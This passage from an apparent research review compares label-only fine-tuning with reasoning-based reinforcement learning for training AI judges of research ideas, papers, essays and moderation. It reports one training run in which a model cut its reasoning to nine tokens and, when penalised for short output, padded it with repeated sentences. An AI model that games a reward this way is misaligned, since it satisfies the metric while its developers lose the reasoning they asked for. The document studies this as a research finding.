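The average label loss is lowest, at 1.28, when those probabilities match the frequencies of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the model instead gave "limited" a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, the average loss would be 2.78, because each of the 60 pitches with other labels would add a large penalty.

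A 0/1 reward favours a different answer. If the model answers with the true frequencies, its average reward is

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.30.

An attempt that answers "limited" earns 0.40 on average, which is above 0.30, so training makes that answer more common. The average then rises above 0.30, and even "fair" becomes a losing answer. The average reward peaks at 0.40, when the model always answers "limited". (Partial credit for near misses would change this arithmetic.)

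| | Label loss | 0/1 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities after ideal training | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Accuracy of the most likely label | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy of a sampled label | 30% | 40% |

Both models are right 40% of the time if the experimenter takes their most likely label. Only the label-trained model's probabilities show that the verdict is uncertain, and an editor would need to know that to decide which pitches to read herself. But if the experimenter samples a label instead, the label-trained model scores ten points lower than the other, although it has learned more. A fair comparison therefore has to report whether the experimenter took the most likely label or sampled one.

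Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, found the same pattern in a real model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to reason about mathematics problems under several rewards, including the usual 0/1 reward and the log-probability of the correct answer given the chain. When the model always chose its most likely next token, the 0/1 version scored 42.7% and the log-probability version 43.3%. With ordinary sampling, the 0/1 version scored 41.4% and the log-probability version 34.7%. The log-probability version gave correct answers much more probability on average, largely because it was less often confidently wrong. Since both versions wrote chains of thought, the overconfidence came from the reward formula, not from reasoning itself.

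The ideal label-trained model is also hard to reach with limited data, so the label loss rewards good calibration but does not guarantee it. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with such losses to choose among listed options. Its average confidence was 0.87, but its accuracy was 0.68. They then had to rescale its probabilities on a separate set of cases to make its confidence match its accuracy.

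### Rewards that restore calibration

A reward can encourage calibration too, if it takes the model's confidence into account. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write its reasoning, an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward was

correct − (*q* − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts.

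In the example of the 100 pitches, answering "limited" with a confidence of 1 earns an average reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The same answer earns 0.16 if the stated confidence is 0.4, its true chance of being right. Answering "fair" with its true chance of 0.3 earns 0.09. The best policy is therefore to give the most likely label and state its true chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The error was 0.37 with the 0/1 reward and 0.03 with their reward. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% with the 0/1 reward to 62.1% with theirs. The model still reports confidence in only one answer, whereas a label-trained model gives a probability for every tier.

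GRPO can make a model poorly calibrated even when the reward is well designed. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell, and based the reward on the log-probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, while accuracy was about the same. When the model leans towards "yes", its rewards vary more if the answer is "no", so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence in those cases. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, also leaves out the division, and adds that with more than two outcomes the division can make a forecast too cautious as well as too bold.

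Models can learn calibrated probabilities from rewards even without a chain of thought. Antunes and colleagues show that a reward of correctness minus the probability given to the chosen answer follows the Brier score on average. *SanSi* (2026) compared that kind of reward with an ordinary supervised loss in three pairs of training runs. Accuracy was similar, and the reward gave slightly better calibration each time. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) found the opposite in a similar model: calibration improved with exact gradients but not with gradients estimated from sampled answers. Antunes and colleagues prefer exact gradients whenever the label is known, because they aim at the same result without the randomness of sampling. Journal tiers are known, so sampling has little benefit for a judge that writes no reasoning.

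A judge can be well calibrated without being accurate. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared judges that write text with decision models, which only return probabilities for listed options. The four best-calibrated judges were all decision models, with calibration errors of 0.019 to 0.031, compared with 0.038 to 0.087 for the judges that write. But a small decision model made more mistakes about whether answers were correct, mainly because it did not reason.

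### Where written reasoning comes from

Fine-tuning on written reasoning uses the same kind of loss as label-only fine-tuning, applied to a longer target:

loss = −log *p*(*z* | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*).

The first term covers the reasons and the second covers the verdict. If the reasons are 100 tokens long and the label is one token, 100 of the 101 predictions the model trains on are about the reasons. How well the training works therefore depends heavily on where the reasons came from.

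Experts can write the reasons, but they may leave out or misreport what they rely on. A stronger model can write them more cheaply. To train models that reason about images, Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, sampled texts from larger models of the same family and filtered them down to about 50,000. This works well when the stronger model is good at the task. Gong and colleagues found that leading models judged research pitches barely better than chance, so a model trained on their reasoning might mostly learn to express poor judgment fluently.

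Showing the writer the label ensures that the text ends in the right verdict, but the writer can then argue for whichever label is given. A writer told that the gaming pitch is "limited" can call the question narrow and the comparison arbitrary, and the same writer, told that it is "exceptional", can call it a timely study of a neglected prejudice. Both texts fit the pitch, but neither shows how to work out the tier. A student trained on such texts has to choose between "narrow" and "timely" without seeing the label. Since that choice practically decides the verdict, the student has to make the judgment before its reasoning can help.

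Training on the model's own chains, keeping only those that reached the right label, avoids part of this problem. The model wrote each chain without seeing the label, so the chain led to the verdict at least once. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves that the gradient of log *P* is the average gradient over a model's successful chains. Fine-tuning on freshly sampled successful chains therefore raises the same quantity as minimizing the label loss, but with reasoning included. The equivalence holds only while the chains come from the current model, so the trainer has to keep sampling new ones.

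Filtering chains of thought by label still keeps some that reached the right label by luck. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a model for one realised outcome can encourage reasoning that rationalises that outcome. A journal's verdict on one paper is also a single outcome, so keeping only the chains that match it carries the same risk.

### Four explanations for an advantage of labels

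If label-only fine-tuning beats reasoning RL on research pitches, at least four explanations are possible, and only the one about words involves tacit knowledge.

| Explanation | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Putting the judgment into words loses information | A reward without reasoning does as well as label-only fine-tuning. Reasoning still does worse with cleaner labels and a reward based on log *P*, but not on tasks where people can state the rule. |
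| The reward is a weak learning signal | A reward without reasoning also does worse than label-only fine-tuning. Reasoning RL catches up when it uses larger groups or climbs log *P*. |
| Noise reinforces bad reasoning | Reasoning RL loses more accuracy than label-only fine-tuning when experimenters corrupt some of the labels, and gains more when they replace single verdicts with pooled ones. |
| Label-only fine-tuning exploits surface cues | A simple program that sees only word counts or length does almost as well. The advantage shrinks on new cases where those cues no longer predict the label. |

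The model can still read the original pitch when it picks a tier after writing a chain of thought. If putting its reasons into words harms the verdict, they would have to do so by drawing the verdict towards whatever the model has just written, as they seemed to do in the vehicle-sorting task.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues report some evidence that seems to support this explanation. On mathematical proofs and general instructions, where no program could check the long answers, the log-probability reward made chains of thought shrink to between 5 and 17 tokens. The models then did about as well as ones fine-tuned on the answers alone, and forcing the chains to stay long made the results worse. Under the same reward, chains stayed long on mathematics problems with short answers, where they helped greatly. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a model may do hidden reasoning while it writes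 a long answer, which it could not do while writing a one-word tier. They also note that another group, which trained for about ten times as long, eventually got better results on long answers by using reasoning.

The image classifier wrote no reasoning and still failed to learn from a 0/1 reward, which supports the weak-signal explanation. This explanation is easy to confuse with the one about noise, because larger groups help with both problems. Deliberately corrupting some labels separates the two explanations better, provided the experimenter also measures how much the same corruption hurts label-only fine-tuning.

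Surface cues could favour label-only fine-tuning because a model that answers directly can use any feature of the text, including ones nobody would give as a reason. For example, a chain of thought is unlikely to mention that pitches from one tier tend to have longer sentences. Antunes and colleagues guard against such shortcuts in their synthetic training data by checking that a classifier cannot predict the labels from features such as length, metadata or particular phrases. They also plant known shortcuts to confirm that the check catches them.

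Their first test on real legal documents shows why a simple baseline matters. The fine-tuned model matched 91.2% of the labels, which came from another model. A program based on word frequencies matched 90.2%, although it did much worse on rare document types. Word frequencies may be good evidence of a legal document's type, but they would be a poor reason to call a research idea exceptional.

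## Experiments that train both ways on the same labels

A few teams have trained a model both on labels alone and with written reasoning. Training on labels alone worked better for comparing research ideas and predicting a conference's decisions. Reasoning RL did as well or better on school essays and content moderation. The two sets of tasks also differ in what the labels record and how the reward worked, so the pattern has more than one possible explanation.

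### Which research idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, had a model predict which of two methods did better on a set of benchmarks, the field's standard tests. The answer could therefore be checked. The model read a research goal and descriptions of the two methods, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules. The team took 6,000 pairs of methods from conference papers for training and 1,585 for testing. They started from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and at least one method in each test pair came out after that model's training data ends. The model saw every pair in both orders, and its answer counted as correct only if it picked the better method both times.

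GPT-4.1 scored 51.4% before fine-tuning and 77.0% after fine-tuning on labels alone. For the reasoning version, the team had GPT-4.1 write several chains of thought for each training pair, discarded those that ended in the wrong answer, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on one of the rest. This version scored 48.0% when the team picked the chain at random and 47.8% when a language model picked it. With 1,585 test pairs, each score is uncertain by two or three points. The 29-point lead for labels is therefore real, but the small drop below the starting score could be chance.

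Wen and colleagues suspect that the chains were often unsound because GPT-4.1 was barely better than guessing. Keeping only the chains that matched the labels could not help much, since even worthless reasoning leads to the right choice between two methods half the time. The team also trained the model only by imitation, never rewarding it for chains it wrote itself, so the result is evidence against training on a poor judge's reasons but has no bearing on reasoning RL.

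Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, added the missing reinforcement learning. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas (10,619 for training and 869 for testing) from public leaderboards for language tasks, and labelled each pair by which idea scored higher on a particular benchmark. The descriptions left out results, dates and the names of authors and models, and no idea appeared in both the training and the test pairs. They started from Qwen3-8B and turned its thinking mode off for label-only fine-tuning and on for reasoning RL. To score on a pair, the model again had to choose the right idea in both orders of presentation, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

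Label-only fine-tuning raised the score from 20.1% to 77.1%. The main reasoning RL version reached 71.4%, and GPT-5 scored 61.1% at its highest reasoning effort without fine-tuning. With 869 test pairs, each fine-tuned score is uncertain by about three points. The gap of nearly six points is probably real, although the true uncertainty is larger because many test pairs share an idea. Most of the gap came from pairs in which the two ideas had fairly close scores. On the 91 pairs with the widest difference in performance, the label-only version scored 84.6% and the reasoning version 83.5%.

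### Two sources of reasons

Mule and colleagues first taught Qwen3-8B to reason by having it imitate two sets of texts. For one set, they asked GPT-5 to judge 2,125 training pairs by writing out criteria and assessing each idea against them. They kept the 1,369 texts that reached the right verdict and used each pair in both orders. After training on this set, Qwen3-8B scored 25.5%, which is about chance.

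The other set of explanations came from the research literature. When a single paper reported results for both ideas in a pair, a language model searched it for the researchers' own explanation of why one had done better. This produced explanations for only 170 pairs. Imitating them brought the trained model's score to 37.5%, a higher score than it got from imitating eight times as many explanations from GPT-5. But the experts had a large advantage because they wrote after seeing the results. Mule and colleagues note that such explanations often contain insights that nobody had until the experiment was over.

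Most of the improvement in both cases came from reinforcement learning, which then raised the scores to 71.4% after fine-tuning on the papers' explanations and 68.9% after fine-tuning on GPT-5's. Fine-tuning on written reasoning therefore did badly on its own here, but it gave the model a style of argument that it kept during reinforcement learning.

### What happened without that start

When Mule and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and used reinforcement learning alone, the model stopped reasoning. Its responses grew very long after about 23,000 training steps, and its rewards fell sharply. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, just enough to satisfy the format and give an answer, and the rewards recovered. They tried penalising responses shorter than 600 characters, but the model then repeated three or four sentences before answering.

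They count this as a failure because they wanted readable justifications, but the model trained this way scored 72.7%, slightly above the versions that still reasoned. Its training also approximates reward without reasoning, a method that is rarely tested. The model scored 4.4 points below label-only fine-tuning and only 1.4 points above the main reasoning version. If those differences hold up, learning by reward lowered the score more than writing reasons did. The evidence is imperfect because the model had reasoned for much of its training before it stopped.

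### New fields and another team's pairs

A method that has learned something general should also do well on unfamiliar pairs. Mule and colleagues tested their models on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, drawn from papers from 2024 or later. They also used 1,750 test pairs from Wen and colleagues. Every score in the table comes from Qwen3-8B. Dr. GRPO, like DAPO, is a variant of GRPO.

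| Training | Original test | Other fields | Borrowed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Papers' explanations, then DAPO | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| Papers' explanations, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5's explanations, then DAPO | 68.9% | 41.1% | 56.5% |
| DAPO alone | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% |

The advantage of labels disappeared in the other fields and on the borrowed pairs. In the other fields, the two versions that started from papers' explanations scored about three points higher than the label-only one, which is within the margin of error. On the borrowed pairs, two of the four reinforcement learning versions scored higher than the label-only version and two scored lower. The best of them led by four points, but this gap is less convincing because Mule and colleagues had not singled out that version beforehand.

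The best version is also weak evidence for reasoning. Its chains of thought got shorter during training and often ended up as superficial claims, such as that one idea was more recent, even though the descriptions had no dates.

Even so, recency was a useful cue. The newer idea won in 57% of the training pairs and the older one in 18%, with the rest from the same year, and a model can often guess an idea's age from the techniques it uses. On the original test, the label-only model got 84.9% of pairs right when the newer idea had won and 69.7% when the older one had. On the 202 same-year pairs, where age could not help, it scored 65.4%, close to the main reasoning version's 64.9%. This hints that part of the label-only model's lead came from recency. But the main reasoning version relied on recency at least as much, and the Dr. GRPO version fell to 58.4% on the same-year pairs, so recency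 does not fully explain the gap.

### Accept or reject

In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models to predict whether conferences accepted papers. These decisions record what people thought of a paper, unlike benchmark scores, which record the results of an experiment. One dataset has 24,888 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes rejected papers as well as accepted ones, and the other has 83,656 machine-learning papers from arXiv, an online archive where researchers post their work. Half the papers in each dataset were accepted, so guessing scores 50%.

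They used two related models, each with seven billion parameters (adjustable weights). Qwen2.5-7B read the text of each paper, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B looked at images of its pages. Label-only fine-tuning trained the models to answer with a single word, "Accept" or "Reject". In reasoning RL, which used GRPO, the model made eight attempts at each paper. The right decision counted for 80% of the reward and the right format for 20%.

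| Model, trained and tested on ICLR papers | Before training (GRPO prompt) | Labels only | GRPO with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading text | 50.1% | 66.0% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, looking at pages | 50.1% | 68.3% | 55.0% |

The test used 1,670 recent papers, so each score is uncertain by a little over two points, and the advantage of labels is far larger than chance would produce. A label-only model trained on arXiv papers had the best score on them, 77.5%. Konan and colleagues trained the GRPO models only on ICLR papers, so this model has no reasoning counterpart.

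This is the widest gap in favour of labels among the comparisons that include reinforcement learning, and the labels are real human verdicts. However, the GRPO models learned so little that the comparison hardly tests whether reasoning suits the task. Under the reasoning prompt, the text model accepted 99% of papers before training and 93% after it, and the trained model ranked accepted papers above rejected ones only 52% of the time. If every paper had the same 99.3% chance of an "Accept" on each attempt, all eight verdicts would be "Accept" in about 95% of groups of eight. In those groups, the model could learn only the format from the reward, which many early attempts got wrong.

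Konan and colleagues give a similar explanation, that one noisy bit per paper is too weak a signal for learning to reason at length. They also tried adding about a thousand filler tokens before the verdict in supervised training, to give the model more computation without asking it for reasons. This did not improve accuracy, so a lack of computation does not seem to have limited the label-only models.

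### How predictable a decision can be

No judge could predict these decisions perfectly, because a different committee might have decided differently. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, has twice had two independent committees judge the same papers. The committees accepted about 26% of papers and disagreed on about 23%. Konan and colleagues used these figures to estimate the highest accuracy any judge could reach.

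Suppose a committee accepts a given paper with probability *p*. Two independent committees then disagree about it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Averaged over all papers, *p* is 0.26 and 2*p*(1 − *p*) is 0.23, which means that the average of *p*² is

(2 × 0.26 − 0.23) ÷ 2 = 0.145.

The averages of *p* and *p*² determine a beta distribution that describes how *p* varies from paper to paper. In the fitted distribution, most papers have a low chance of acceptance and a few have a good one. A judge who knew every paper's *p* would be right about 83.3% of the time at the conference's natural acceptance rate. With equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, the judge would do best to predict acceptance whenever *p* exceeds 0.26, and would be right about 80.2% of the time.

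By this estimate, the best ICLR model got about three-fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. Konan and colleagues call 80.2% a soft reference point because it comes from a different conference and assumes a particular shape for the curve. The 80.2% figure applies even less well to the 77.5% on arXiv papers, whose labels come from another source. The team counted a paper as accepted if its title appeared in a conference's proceedings, and as rejected if it used the conference's template but never appeared there. Authors often post the accepted version after review, so some papers labelled "Accept" may include improvements reviewers asked for.

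### Shortcuts the controls removed, and one they could not

Accepted papers often look different from rejected ones for reasons unrelated to quality. In one earlier dataset that Konan and colleagues checked, every accepted paper showed its authors' names and almost no rejected paper did, so a model could score well just by checking for names. They therefore removed names, affiliations, acknowledgments and links to code, and rebuilt the arXiv papers from their source files in the anonymous format that conferences use for review. They also left out ICLR's 2024 papers, because the accepted ones were available only in their final published layout. When they blanked out the names in those papers, the space left behind still shifted the text, and the model's accuracy remained suspiciously high.

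Length is harder to remove because it is a property of the paper itself. A simple statistical formula using only features such as word count, number of references and sentence length predicted 61.1% of ICLR decisions, and length had the largest weight. The label-only text model scored about five points higher than this formula, and both GRPO models scored well below it.

The results with page images suggest that label-only fine-tuning can also teach a model to judge a paper by general impression. When the team shrank ten pages into a single image, the share of words the untrained model could read fell from about 80% to 30%, but a model trained on such images lost only 2.2 points of accuracy. Much of the evidence therefore seems to lie in layout, figures and overall polish. An experienced reviewer may take these in at a glance without being able to explain them, which fits the idea of tacit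 judgment, but they may be a poor guide to the quality of the research.

### Essays and moderation

The result was the opposite for school essays. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on a public collection of 12,978 essays by American students, each scored by human graders. They trained one version to output only the score and another, using GRPO, to write feedback on the essay before giving a score.

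Their measure, quadratic weighted kappa, extends the kappa used for peer reviewers to ordered scores. It penalizes a miss of two marks four times as heavily as a miss of one. The label-only version scored 0.784 and the GRPO version 0.803, close to an estimated human ceiling of 0.805. The difference is small, but the GRPO version did better on all eight essay questions.

The feedback may have contributed little to this result. The full GRPO version also rewarded good feedback, which another language model checked against a list of criteria. When Jin and colleagues rewarded only the score, the result was nearly the same, at 0.802, but the feedback became much worse. Human evaluators preferred the untrained model's feedback in 89% of comparisons. On one essay question, the feedback improved early in training and then deteriorated while the scores kept getting more accurate. Jin and colleagues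 suggest that the model first used the feedback to work out a score, and later learned to predict the score directly.

The type of reward is another possible explanation. Label-only fine-tuning treats a 3 and a 9 as equally wrong when the right score is 10. The GRPO reward depended on the distance from the right score, so near misses got partial credit, as they do in kappa. The experiment did not include a version trained with that reward and no feedback, which would have shown whether the feedback contributed anything.

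Reasoning RL seems to have a much bigger advantage in content moderation. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) covers three tasks at Meta in which a model decides whether content breaks a policy. Reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat label-only fine-tuning on tens of thousands.

However, the labels differed. The few hundred labels came from the same careful process as the test labels, while the larger set may have been less accurate. Also, only a quarter of the reward depended on the verdict. The rest depended on the format, length and quality of the reasoning, which another model or a human checked against written criteria. When the reward covered little more than the verdict, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. On one task, adding the other rewards raised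 Qwen3-8B's F1, a score that penalizes both false alarms and missed violations, from 0.49 to 0.61, although the margins of error overlap.

Two other results from Meta help explain why reasoning RL did so badly on conference papers. Increasing the attempts per case from 8 to 64 raised the score from 0.17 to 0.65 on one moderation task and from 0.53 to 0.62 on another. Konan and colleagues used 8 attempts, and Mule and colleagues used 4. The Meta team also found that training on 61 examples where the untrained model's attempts disagreed worked about as well as training on the full set of 677. A model that accepts nearly every paper starts with very few such examples.

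Training on labels can also fail badly when a task requires working through steps. In *Reasoning-Intensive Regression*, Tchuindjo and Khattab (2026) asked models how far into a faulty mathematical solution the first error appears. A small model trained on labels gave nearly the same answer every time, and its agreement with the truth was 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-5, with a detailed prompt and no training, reached 0.69. The two models are very different, so this is not a fair test of two training methods. Tchuindjo and Khattab treat essay grading as an easier task that may not need step-by-step reasoning, which fits the finding that better feedback did not produce better scores.

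### Verdicts and outcomes

These results support premise 4 only if the labels record judgments. In the two studies of research ideas, the labels instead record the outcomes of experiments, which anyone with enough computing power could check. A model could therefore predict them well without having learned anything that an expert knows.

Experts may have no skill at this task for a model to learn. Wen and colleagues had 25 researchers judge 45 pairs in their own areas, and the majority vote of five researchers was right 48.9% of the time. The study's fine-tuned model, helped by a program that searches earlier papers, scored 64.4% on the same pairs. Tacit judgment is reliable by definition, and these experts did no better than chance. A test of only 45 pairs could have missed some skill, but the advantage of labels on this task is still not evidence about tacit judgment.

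ICLR decisions are the closest match to journal tiers because people make them without a precise rule. Essay graders have a scoring guide and moderators have a written policy, and both studies put these rules in the model's prompt. Training on labels worked better for ICLR decisions, which nobody can fully explain, while training with reasoning worked better for the two tasks with written rules, as premise 4 predicts. But the reasoning models that outperformed label training also had rewards that gave partial credit or used extra criteria, while those that did worse were rewarded almost entirely for getting the answer right. This difference in rewards could explain the whole pattern.

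| Task | What the label records | Starting model | Labels only | With reasoning | What was not equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two research ideas (Wen and colleagues) | Outcome on several benchmarks | GPT-4.1 | 77.0% | 48.0% | The model imitated its own reasoning and earned no rewards |
| Better of two research ideas (Mule and colleagues) | Outcome on one benchmark | Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 71.4% | The reasoning version also learned from explanations of 170 pairs |
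| Accept or reject, from text (Konan and colleagues) | Conference's verdict | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.0% | 56.1% | Two passes through the data for labels, one for GRPO |
| Accept or reject, from page images (Konan and colleagues) | Conference's verdict | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.3% | 55.0% | As above |
| Essay score (Jin and colleagues) | Graders' verdict, with a scoring guide | Qwen3.5-9B | Kappa 0.784 | Kappa 0.803 | GRPO gave partial credit and rewarded good feedback |
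| Policy violations (Liu and colleagues) | Reviewers' verdict, under a written policy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Often no better, with tens of thousands of labels | Often as good or better, with 200 to 661 labels | Different labels, and extra rewards for reasoning, length and format |

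## Where training on reasoning does better

Labels worked better for conference decisions and research ideas, but the most successful model for judging research so far learned by reasoning. Evidence for reasoning also comes from models that judge chatbot answers, creative writing and software decisions, and from methods that combine reasoning with labels.

### Predicting citations

Like the philosopher David Hume, Tong and colleagues hold that the joint verdict of qualified judges can establish a standard of taste. For research, they treat citations as that verdict. From 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv up to 2024, they built 720,341 training pairs, each with two papers from the same subfield and about the same time. The less-cited paper had at least eight fewer citations than the other and at most 70% as many, so a pair with 26 and 18 citations would qualify.

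The judge read both titles, abstracts and dates, wrote a chain of thought and predicted which paper had more citations. The reward was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. The judge made eight attempts at each pair, so one pass through the data produced about 5.8 million chains of thought.

The main test used 1,000 new pairs with wider gaps in citations. The judge had to choose correctly in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score 25%. Training raised the score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from 58.1% to 77.3%, and that of one with 30 billion from 69.7% to 82.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training.

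The judges had not simply memorised which papers became famous, since they also improved on papers that appeared after the release of both starting models. Each model gained 11.9 points on these papers. On the full set of 904 pairs of papers from 2025, the smaller model improved from 64.7% to 80.9% and the larger one from 71.7% to 83.1%.

The skill also carried over to peer review. In an earlier version of the study, the smaller model's accuracy at picking which of two ICLR submissions had the higher review scores rose from 65.3% to 79.1%. But these pairs were easy because the papers came from the top and bottom tenths of each year's submissions. In biology, the gains were only 3.1 and 5.6 points on 160 pairs, both within the margin of error.

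This result is strong evidence against the view that a model must lose a tacit judgment by putting it into words. A field's preference among papers is a good example of collective tacit knowledge, and these models learned to predict it while writing reasons. The result also shows that RL on written reasoning can work despite lucky guesses, even when there are only two options.

But Tong and colleagues did not train a label-only model on the same pairs, so their study shows that reasoning RL can teach this judgment, but not whether labels alone would have taught it better. It also doesn't show that the written reasons produced the verdicts. In one example, the larger judge correctly chose a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on generating training data, and gave the reason that such algorithms stay useful for longer. That reason is sensible, but a model answering directly could have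 relied on the same features of the two abstracts.

### How citations differ from journal tiers

A citation count should be less noisy than a journal tier because it adds up the choices of many researchers, while a tier rests on the opinions of a few people. Tong and colleagues also discarded pairs with similar counts, whereas journal editors have to decide on borderline papers too.

Citations have their own biases. Papers on crowded topics have more potential citers, and famous authors attract more attention than unknown ones. Matching papers by subfield and date only partly removes these effects, so Tong and colleagues built further tests from papers by the same academic and from papers on closely related topics. They report that the gains persisted.

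The material being judged also differs, because an abstract usually gives the findings, while a research pitch like the one about video gaming leaves them out. Predicting the influence of a finished study is probably easier than recognising a promising question before anyone knows the answer.

### Scoring chatbot answers

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a matched comparison. Its judge models read a request and two chatbot answers, and score each answer from 1 to 10. The team trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B by supervised fine-tuning and another by GRPO with reasoning, using the same set of examples scored by GPT-4. On about 1,000 test cases with human verdicts, the model had an F1 of 59.8 before this training. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 68.0 and GRPO to 75.1.

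The comparison is weaker because the supervised model was not trained on labels alone. In the example that Chen and colleagues give, it writes its scores and then an explanation. The explanation comes too late to affect the scores, so the model is in effect answering directly.

The GRPO reward also gave extra credit for scores close to GPT-4's and for a clear enough gap between the two answers' scores. Without those bonuses, F1 fell to 70.4, so about two-thirds of GRPO's seven-point lead depended on the design of the reward. The same doubt applies to the school essays.

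Chen and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning helps less as judging requires more reasoning. To test this, they asked a language model to rate how much reasoning each judgment needed, from 1 to 10. They counted judgments rated 5 or higher as requiring reasoning, then grouped the test cases by the kind of app each request suited.

| Kind of request | Share needing reasoning | F1 gain from supervised fine-tuning | Additional gain with GRPO |
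|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 6.7% | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Social and professional networks | 11.5% | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| Search and information | 18.5% | 14.1 | 2.3 |
| Everyday services | 24.2% | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 5.6 | 4.5 |

The GRPO column rises steadily, but each row has only 104 to 195 cases, too few to measure a difference of a few points. The supervised column declines less regularly. With five categories, chance alone would produce a trend at least that regular about one time in six.

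The ratings are also questionable. In one case, the task was to solve a cubic equation, and the two answers were 2 and 0. The rating model gave this judgment a 3, which counts as not needing reasoning, and wrongly labelled 2 as correct, when the real solution is 4. It gave a 7 to a choice between a repetitive paragraph on American history and a list of dated events, though most readers could make that choice at a glance.

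The experiment is still good evidence that reasoning RL can beat supervised fine-tuning at judging answers, but it is weaker evidence that the need for reasoning explains the advantage.

### Being correct and being liked

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows a better test of that explanation because it reports accuracy separately for two kinds of judgment. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO to choose the better of two answers, using 22,000 artificial pairs. For mathematics problems, the worse answer was wrong. For everyday requests, a language model distorted the request and answered the distorted version, so the worse answer was fluent but addressed the wrong question.

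One part of the test contains pairs of answers where people voted for the one they preferred. The other contains answers that a program or answer key can check. The last row of the table shows a judge from another developer that outputs a score without reasoning.

| Judge | Human preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, before training | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| J1-Llama-70B, after reasoning RL | 66.3% | 72.9% |
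| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, score only | 68.3% | 66.7% |

Reasoning RL raised accuracy by 7.2 points on correctness but by only 0.4 points on preference. The score-only judge led on preference but trailed on correctness. Another reasoning judge, trained on the same 22,000 pairs with a different algorithm, showed the same pattern, scoring 65.6% on preference and 70.2% on correctness.

This pattern fits the idea that reasoning helps most when a judge can check something. A judge that reasons in writing can redo a calculation and find the mistake, but it can't check in the same way which of two friendly replies people will like. The training data could also explain the pattern. From the artificial pairs, the model mostly learned to notice when an answer contained an error or misread the request, so it had little chance to learn what people prefer among good answers. The score-only judge learned from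 237,000 pairs, about ten times as many, and started from a different model, so its lead on preference may not come from omitting the reasoning.

### Creative writing

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, report a large advantage for reasoning in judging creative writing, where labels ought to do better because readers often can't explain why one story is better than another. They assembled 1,800 pairs of texts written by language models, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres from poetry to advertising. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The team kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, and screened out texts with factual errors or serious grammatical mistakes.

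Four classifiers that output a single score for each text picked the better text in a pair 52.7% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a judge that writes its reasoning before choosing, was right on 81.8% of the English pairs and 73.3% of the Chinese ones.

If the reasoning caused that gap, it would seriously weaken the case for labels. But Ying and colleagues compared finished models from several developers without matching their starting models or training data. The sizes were broadly similar, at 7 to 27 billion parameters for the classifiers and 7 to 14 billion for the reasoning judges. One of the four classifiers, AceMath-7B, comes from a project on mathematical reasoning, so its low score is weak evidence about classifiers trained to judge prose.

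The average for classifiers may also contain a mistake. The paper gives AceMath-7B and a 27-billion-parameter classifier the same English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

Reasoning judges also differed widely from one another. Two others in the RM-R1 series scored 56.8% and 62.5% on the English pairs, neither higher than the best classifier's 62.6%. The weakest reasoning judge had the same number of parameters as the one that scored 81.8%, so the 25-point gap between them must come from something other than size or the use of reasoning. Among 14 general-purpose models not specially trained as judges, those built to reason were no more accurate than the rest.

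The control for length is weaker than Ying and colleagues imply by describing the texts as matched. The standard deviation of length was 1,802 for the preferred English texts and 593 for the rejected ones, so the two texts in many pairs must have differed considerably in length. A judge might have used that difference as a surface cue.

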